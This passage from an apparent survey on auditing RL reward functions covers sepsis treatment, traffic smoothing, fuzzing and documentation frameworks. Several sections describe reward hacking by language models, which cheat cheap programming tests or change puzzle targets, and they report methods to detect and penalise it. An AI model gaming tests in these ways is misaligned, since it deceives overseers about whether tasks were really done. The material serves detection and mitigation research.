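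In an exploratory run with a different model, the agent mainly compared the first and last checkpoints. It correctly detected hacking but put the onset at step 631 instead of the reference step, 116. The shortcut was absent at the first checkpoint and widespread at the last, as it would be whether hacking had begun at step 50 or step 600. An engineer who believed the agent might restore the model from step 600, nearly 500 steps after the reference onset.

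In the successful searches, the agent sampled the whole run, identified a likely shortcut, measured how common it was at intermediate checkpoints and narrowed the interval. If a shortcut stays common once it has spread, an auditor can find its onset among 631 steps in about ten checks by halving the interval each time. Real frequencies fluctuate, so the auditor should also read several checkpoints around the suspected onset. Wang and colleagues recommend showing that the behaviour was rare beforehand, then rose sharply and continued to earn reward.

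The agent was designed for rewards from a language-model judge. The search can be simpler with a hand-written reward, because engineers can log each term separately and see which one rises. On the merging road, an auditor could test each training checkpoint and count how often the ramp car stops.

### Where to spend a limited number of strong checks

Some tasks have a reliable check that takes too many resources to run on every attempt. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to ration such checks for language models that learn from less demanding tests. Training compares each attempt with others at the same problem, so an attempt that passes the test by cheating is reinforced most when few of the others pass.

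In their LeetCode programming environment, an attempt earns 3.5 for passing the cheap test and 0.5 for a valid program that fails. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts pass by cheating and the other 12 fail. The average is 1.25, so each cheat is 2.25 above it and training reinforces cheating. If a strong check catches all four and they receive 0.5 like any other failure, all 16 rewards are equal and training learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues instead give a caught cheat

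$$2b - a$$

where $a$ is the reward for a pass and $b$ the reward for a failure. Here that is −2.5. The average falls to −0.25 and each cheat is now 2.25 below it, so training discourages cheating exactly as strongly as it would have encouraged it.

Li and colleagues' method checks whole groups of attempts, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until it has checked a set share of all passes. In a group of 16, after dividing by the spread of the rewards, a lone pass is 3.75 above the average, while each of 12 passes is only 0.56 above it. All passes earn the same reward, so an auditor looking only for the highest rewards could not tell which to check first. They prove that their order minimises the total push towards cheating among designs that choose whole groups by their number of passes and use a fixed penalty. The proof requires that a check never becomes more valuable as the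 number of passes in its group rises.

Training began with a model that cheated in about a quarter of its attempts and continued for 40 steps. Caught cheats received −2.5 in every row of this table except the first, which had no checks:

| Passes checked in LeetCode | Cheating in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4% |
| A third, chosen singly at random | 45.6% to 55.8% |
| A third, in randomly ordered groups | 36.3% to 51.7% |
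| A third, fewest passes first | Close to zero |
| A fifth, fewest passes first | 0.12% and 0.27% |
| A tenth, fewest passes first | 40.2% and 45.0% |

At a budget of one third, the method used about half as many strong checks as checking random groups did, because there were fewer passes to check once cheating had stopped. The penalty mattered as much as the order in which groups were checked. When caught cheats received only 0.5, checking the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step left cheating at 46.4 per cent.

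The method also worked on arithmetic puzzles in which the model could cheat by changing the target number. The model's accuracy on new problems was within about two points of the accuracy achieved by checking every pass, with only 28 per cent as many checks. Li and colleagues tested only models with 3 and 4 billion parameters and treated the strong check as reliable. They warn that training would push a model towards whatever the strong check misses.

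This approach suits programmed rewards that give a clear pass or fail. An insulin reward is graded, so there are no passes to count, and only a simulator could repeat the same patient's day 16 times. An auditor could adapt the approach by running a more detailed patient simulator on the days that training is about to reinforce most, but the study does not test this.

### Searching for situations where a policy fails

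Adaptive stress testing and fuzzing search for situations in which a fixed policy fails, so they test the policy rather than the reward. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, searched for the most likely path to a near mid-air collision with a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system. A second learner controls the system's surroundings in a simulator, and its task is to solve the following problem, as *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states it:

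$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t} P(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t) \quad\text{with}\quad s_t \in E$$

The actions $a$ are disturbances, such as a pedestrian's movements, and $E$ is the set of failure states. Suppose a car could hit a pedestrian either after three independent movements that each have a probability of one in ten, or after a sensor error with a probability of one in a million. The search should report the first path because it is more likely, with a probability of one in a thousand. Lee also describes a version that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which could be used to compare policies from before and after a change to the reward.

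The search also uses a hand-written reward, which can itself be faulty. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, note that rewarding likely disturbances can teach the tester to choose only ordinary ones and never find a failure. A bonus for bringing the car and pedestrian closer together can help, but writing one requires knowledge of the task. Their alternative search algorithm found failures without such a bonus. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the original method also tends to find accidents no car could have avoided and to repeat the same types of failure.

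Fuzzing usually changes the starting conditions, runs the policy and uses the results to choose new conditions. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave five fuzzers and random testing 12 hours each on three tasks. A failure meant that a car did not climb a hill in time, that a two-legged robot fell, or that a car in the CARLA simulator collided or did not reach its destination in time. Failures counted only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded from the same start, which showed that they were avoidable. The table gives the percentage of tests that revealed a new failure of this kind:

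| Method | What guides the search | Hill climbing | Walking | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Nothing | 0.91% | 1.81% | 6.61% |
| MDPFuzz | Results of earlier tests | 1.31% | 3.32% | 15.19% |
| CureFuzz | Novelty of the situation | 1.21% | 1.14% | 6.33% |
| G-Model | A generative model of unusual starts | 0.49% | 1.04% | 7.92% |
| SeqDivFuzz | Difference from earlier runs | 1.21% | 1.32% | 3.81% |
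| QDFuzz | Variety of behaviour | 1.20% | 5.56% | 9.02% |

Nobody knows how many faults a policy has, so these rates do not measure the share of faults that each method finds. MDPFuzz found the most failures on every task, but its driving failures fell into only two clusters of similar behaviour, compared with about six for random testing. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), which introduced CureFuzz, reports that it outperformed earlier methods. In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, CureFuzz found slightly fewer driving failures than random testing (140 against 157), though from a wider variety of starting conditions. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) had already found that a simpler version of MDPFuzz, without its computationally intensive measure of test coverage, worked better than the original.

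### When the reward defines failure

Some testing methods define failure by the reward, so they cannot find errors in it. AgentFuzz, a fuzzer described by Kang and colleagues, marks a run as failed if its total reward falls below a threshold. Under the published CARLA reward that Knox and colleagues audited, a parked car scores 0, a car that crashes halfway scores 501 and a completed trip scores 1,003. With a threshold of 400, the fuzzer would report the parked car as a failure but not the crash. Raising the threshold to 600 would catch this crash but not one 10 metres before the destination, which scores 991.

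Defining failure separately, perhaps from a hazard analysis, solves only part of the problem if the reward still guides the search. The original *MDPFuzz* (2021) used cumulative reward as one of its guides. A search that favours low returns would run more tests from starting conditions where the car stays parked than from those where it crashes halfway.

An auditor can combine fuzzing with the attribution test. For each failure that Kang and colleagues counted, a second policy had completed the task from the same start. If the second policy's run scores lower than the failed run under the training reward, the reward is at fault. They did not make this comparison. They found that retraining on the failures made most policies more robust, but retraining with the same reward is unlikely to remove a failure that the reward scores above success.

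The second policy should not be one trained on the suspect reward. If it were, both policies might fail in the same way, and the check would discard the failure as unavoidable. Human recordings or a policy trained on a different reward would be a better reference.

### Methods for hand-written and learned rewards

The attribution test, the comparison with a trusted policy and the search for failures all suit hand-written rewards, because they need only the system's behaviour and, for attribution, a way to compute its score. They can also work with learned rewards.

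*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method specifically for learned reward models. One language model searches for answers that exploit the reward model, while a classifier learns to recognise these answers from the reward model's internal activations. Later training multiplies each reward by a factor between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 when the classifier suspects an exploit. On programming tasks with one model, this reduced the rate of cheating from 56.9 per cent under ordinary training to 18.4 per cent.

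A formula has no internal activations, so a version of the classifier for hand-written rewards would have to use trajectories instead. It would also need a different way to reduce the reward, such as subtracting a penalty. The insulin reward that Fox and colleagues wrote is never positive, and multiplying a reward of −50 by 0.1 would raise it to −5, making a suspected exploit more attractive.

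## Reports from systems in use and the records auditors can ask for

Most of the tests described so far used simulators or benchmarks, in which an auditor can repeat a run and often knows the true reward. Clinicians cannot rerun a patient's treatment from the same starting point. When a hand-written reward is applied to real data, a bad result may come from the reward, the data or the evaluation method, and outsiders can tell these apart only if the designers kept the right records.

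### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs and can cause dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels), but the best doses are uncertain. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used hospital records to train a system that recommends doses. It learned from 17,083 patients, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. The system assigns each four-hour block of a patient's stay to one of 750 states and recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

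The reward is +100 if the patient is alive at 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards. The survival reward in *medR* has the same form but counts survival at discharge. Without discounting, raising survival from 60 to 70 per cent raises the average return from 20 to 40. Few published rewards are as easy to interpret or as close to what patients want.

Even this reward depends on how hospitals record deaths. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, note that the system's developers used deaths in hospital where they had no 90-day records. If a patient goes home on day 20 and dies on day 60, the reward is −100 when the records run to 90 days but +100 when they stop at discharge.

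The team tested the system only on past records. In a second set of records, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses the system would have recommended. The claim that the system would do better than the doctors is an inference from this pattern, which may have arisen because the sickest patients were more likely to receive other doses.

### Why giving no drugs scored well

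Jeter and colleagues noticed that a policy of giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the doctors' treatment in most of the 500 versions of the model built for the original paper.

The likely cause is the method of evaluation, weighted importance sampling. It estimates the return of a new policy $\pi$ from the returns $G_i$ of past patients:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

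A patient's weight $w_i$ is high if the new policy is more likely than the doctors to choose the treatments the patient received. It is zero if the patient received any treatment that the new policy would never have chosen.

Suppose doctors give no drugs to 60 mildly ill patients, of whom 57 survive, and give drugs to 40 severely ill patients, of whom 24 survive. Overall, 81 of the 100 survive, so the doctors' policy scores 62. Evaluating a no-drug policy gives zero weight to all 40 treated patients, so its score of 90 is based only on the mildly ill ones. The estimate doesn't include what would happen to the severely ill patients without treatment.

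The reward function scores every patient in this example correctly. An auditor could read and approve it, and the no-drug policy would still appear to do better than the doctors.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) reply in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agree that the estimate for the no-drug policy covers only the healthiest patients, but deny that the same bias explains their system's high score. They would expect a system with this bias to recommend no drugs, but theirs recommends, on average, more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors gave.

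This is a good answer to the charge that the system learned to withhold treatment. But the system's score still depends on patients whose doctors chose similar doses, and those patients may have had better prospects. The team also used such scores to choose among candidate policies, so any bias in them could have affected the recommendations as well as the reported result.

Komorowski and colleagues also used their model to simulate 2.5 million courses of treatment under the doctors' policy. The model predicted mortality of 22.47 per cent, and actual mortality was 22.5 per cent. This supports the model's accuracy for the treatments that patients usually received, but is weak evidence of its accuracy for other doses.

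### Survival or blood pressure

Jeter and colleagues also criticise the reward, arguing that a system rewarded only for survival may fail to learn how blood pressure relates to the need for drugs. It might then leave low pressure untreated, or give vasopressors to patients whose pressure is normal. In their own version of the system, they found a patient whose pressure stayed below the recommended 65 mmHg for hours while the system recommended nothing.

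That version used a different model, one-hour blocks and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. Komorowski and colleagues reply that one patient in a different model shows nothing about the AI Clinician. They based the reward on survival because trials had found that improving short-term measures, including blood pressure, can worsen long-term survival. *Artificial intelligence in health care* also reports growing doubt that a single blood pressure target suits every patient.

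A potential-based bonus for blood pressure would not settle this dispute, because it leaves the best policy unchanged and the AI Clinician uses policy iteration, which calculates the best policy for its model exactly. A different kind of bonus could change the recommendations, but only to treatments with the same or lower survival in the model. The argument for adding one is that the model's survival estimates may be wrong.

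Estimated returns are least reliable for rare treatments. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises a 2019 critique suggesting that reinforcement learning may recommend dangerous treatments for the sickest patients. The usual treatments for these patients have consistently low returns, while a rare treatment can have a high estimated return by chance.

Suppose half of all severely ill patients survive whatever doctors do, and that ten unusual treatments have been tried on five patients each. The chance that at least four of the five survive is 19 per cent for any one treatment, but the chance that this happens with at least one of the ten is about 87 per cent. A system that picks the treatment with the highest average survival would probably recommend an unusual treatment that is no better than the usual one.

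To guard against this, Komorowski and colleagues limited the system to doses that doctors had used relatively often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of patients had received the recommended treatment. It was less common in the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total.

Later studies have not established which reward is better. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* found that changing the reward, the inputs, the time steps or even the random seed could significantly change a sepsis policy. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) added a reward for short-term changes in a mortality index, which brought the policy closer to what doctors do. But agreement with doctors is weak evidence that a reward is better when the aim is to improve on their treatment.

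*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) notes that newer methods also rely on estimates from past records, so reliable benchmarks of their performance "remain elusive". Some researchers have instead tested how doctors respond to AI treatment advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) scores physicians' choices against experts' ratings of each treatment, which are another proxy for survival.

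### Fuel-saving cars on a highway

In November 2022, researchers put 100 automated cars into ordinary traffic on a highway in Nashville to smooth out the waves of braking and accelerating that waste fuel. The cars used various control algorithms, according to *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023). In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024), Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues describe two controllers they trained by reinforcement learning. One sets the car's acceleration directly. The other, which they used in the field test, adjusts the speed and gap settings of the car's own cruise control.

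The reward for the acceleration controller shows how designers dealt with a known exploit, although it cannot explain what happened on the road. With the weights that Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report, it is

$$r_t = -0.06\,\bar E_t - 0.02\,a_t^2 - 0.6\,[h_t \text{ out of range}] - 0.005\,\frac{h_t}{v_t}\,[h_t > 10 \text{ and } v_t > 1]$$

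Here $\bar E_t$ is the average fuel use of the car and the 24 human-driven cars behind it, $a_t$ is the car's acceleration, $v_t$ is its speed in metres per second, and $h_t$ is the gap in metres to the car ahead. Each square bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The last two terms are there because a car can save the most fuel by stopping, but they don't always penalise it for doing so. A car travelling at 1.1 metres per second, 110 metres behind the next car, loses 0.5 points a step through the last term. If it slows to 1 metre per second or stops, neither term penalises it at that distance. A separate rule limits the damage by forcing the car to accelerate once the gap reaches 120 metres.

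It also matters whether a training run covers a fixed distance or lasts a fixed time. Jang and colleagues explain that minimising fuel over a fixed length of road is equivalent to rewarding fuel economy. However, the training runs that Lichtlé and colleagues describe last a fixed 50 seconds. Suppose the car ahead drives 1,000 metres in that time, while the controlled car falls from 30 to nearly 120 metres behind it. The controlled car covers about 910 metres, so it burns roughly 9 per cent less fuel with no improvement in fuel economy.

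For the cruise-control design, the team trained one controller for low speeds and one for high speeds, and compared them in simulation. In free-flowing traffic, the low-speed controller cut fuel use per mile by 25 per cent but cut average speed by 28 per cent. The team combined the two controllers for the road version. In free-flowing simulated traffic, this version kept to normal speeds and saved no fuel, while in stop-and-go waves it used 17 per cent less fuel per mile and was only 2 per cent slower.

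Anyone who compared fuel use alone would have preferred the low-speed controller in free-flowing traffic, where it drove slowly in simulation. The slow driving does not show that the reward was faulty, because the designers did not intend the controller for those conditions.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Test suites for programming tasks are also hand-written scorers. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The sample was not random, so this percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. If every other problem were sound, the 82 would make up 16 per cent of it. OpenAI also estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark,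 were broken.

These tests were used to score finished models, not as training rewards. OpenAI observed that they reject valid programs. A model trained on them might learn to guess their arbitrary requirements, or it might only learn more slowly, but both possibilities are inferences.

### What a Reward Report would contain

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that designers keep updating for as long as a system is in use. The document has six sections, which cover basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people and institutions affected, the implementation, the evaluation, and maintenance. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) recommends the document to regulators as well as designers.

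Several of its questions would have brought out the disputed points in the sepsis case:

| Question in a Reward Report | Possible entry for the AI Clinician |
|---|---|
| Which measures does the reward include? | Survival at 90 days |
| Which measures does it leave out, and why monitor them? | Blood pressure, because long periods of low pressure are dangerous |
| Do all data sources measure the reward in the same way? | No, some records stop when the patient leaves hospital |
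| How far do the offline results apply to real use? | The method also gives a high score to a policy of no treatment |
| What has changed since the last version, and why? | Any change to the reward, the time steps or the permitted doses |

The form also includes questions about known cases of reward hacking in the same field and how the designers scaled the reward terms. For the highway cars, an honest answer would mention the risk that they stop and list the four weights.

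However, the form does not require the return for any particular trajectory, so a complete report could still miss the problem at 1 metre per second. It also does not explicitly require the discount factor, the time step or the rules for ending an episode, which most of the driving papers left out. An auditor should request these separately, along with the returns for a few good and bad runs.

### SAFE-RL

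In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) present SAFE-RL, a framework that divides safety into three goals and ten subgoals and requires designers to answer 17 questions with evidence. The framework uses questions because a conventional safety case, which sets out to support a claim, can encourage people to look only for evidence that confirms it.

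Applying SAFE-RL to the highway cars would have produced a record of the safeguards around the controller, such as the acceleration controller's rule that brakes the car whenever a cautious estimate of the time to collision falls to 6 seconds. The framework also covers whether the system can detect unfamiliar situations, whether a person can take control, and whether there will be enough information to analyse a failure.

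The reward function does not appear in any of SAFE-RL's ten subgoals, so the framework cannot replace a reward audit. The quality of the evidence also depends on who answers the framework's questions. Three experts applied it to their own projects, and one had no complete answer to the question of how the system would detect unfamiliar situations. That expert assumed that the aircraft would already have some way to detect anomalies.

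### Hazard analysis with RL-STPA

A hazard analysis starts from the harm to prevent, whether or not the reward function includes it. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, an established method that treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts list losses and hazards, divide the task into phases, and ask how the system's actions in each phase could cause a hazard. They then test the trained policy under disturbances such as wind and sensor noise, and use the results to set operating limits or change the training.

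Applied to the AI Clinician, the method's four types of unsafe action might produce these entries:

| Type of unsafe action | Example for a vasopressor |
|---|---|
| Missing | The system recommends none although blood pressure is dangerously low |
| Unneeded | The system recommends one although blood pressure is normal |
| Badly timed | The drug comes hours late because the system works in four-hour blocks |
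| Wrong duration | The drug stops before the patient recovers, or continues for too long |

Jeter and colleagues raised versions of the first three entries after publication. A hazard analysis could have listed them before training, and each could have become a paired test. The analysis would not have settled whether blood pressure belongs in the reward.

Senczyszyn and colleagues tried their method on a simulated delivery drone that had to fly around a tree. The drone succeeded in all 20 runs without wind, but in 55 per cent of runs in wind of 9 metres per second and 40 per cent at 18. Even without wind, it came closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre minimum, which the success rate did not show. The team added training in wind and changed the reward to penalise flying too close.

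They do not report how the drone performed after these changes. They also do not compare the returns of close and distant flights under the original reward, so the close flights could have come from a weak penalty or from incomplete training.

The conclusion that the drone is safe in conditions like those in training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second, is too strong. The drone failed one of 20 runs at that wind speed, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22 per cent.

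Their formula for scoring the drone's distance from obstacles needs an audit of its own. With a threshold $d_{\text{thresh}}$ and a measured distance $d$, it is

$$\text{penalty} = -5\,\frac{d_{\text{thresh}} - d}{d_{\text{thresh}}}$$

With a threshold of 0.25 metres, a drone 0.1 metres from the tree correctly scores −3, but a drone 1 metre away scores +15, and the score keeps rising with distance. The team presumably applied the formula only inside the threshold, but the paper does not state that condition. A written record can therefore include the reward formula but omit a condition an auditor needs to calculate the reward.

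### Legal duties

When the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Gilbert and colleagues noted that it called for documentation suited to different kinds of risk. Annex IV of the Act requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to describe what the system is designed to optimise for. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment that entered into force that month postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

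"Survival at 90 days" would be a truthful but incomplete description of a product like the AI Clinician. It would not reveal that some records stop at discharge, or that the evaluation favours giving no drugs. "Fuel economy" would also be incomplete for the highway cars, because it omits the terms that discourage stopping. An auditor would still have to ask for the code, the training settings and the test results.

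### Do records prevent failures?

The papers that introduce Reward Reports, SAFE-RL and RL-STPA do not show that such records prevent failures. Gilbert and colleagues work through examples, Dearstyne and colleagues collect answers from three experts, and Senczyszyn and colleagues leave the results of retraining to future work. None of the papers compares projects that kept these records with similar projects that did not. Researchers could test whether the records help by giving designers the same task, asking half to complete a Reward Report, and counting how many rewards in each group lead to the right behaviour.

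A more certain benefit of good records for auditors is that both sides of a dispute can examine the same system. Jeter and colleagues asked for the AI Clinician's code in October 2018 and received a link to it in February 2019. By then they had built their own version with different patients and shorter time steps, and much of the argument that followed was about whether the original had the same faults.
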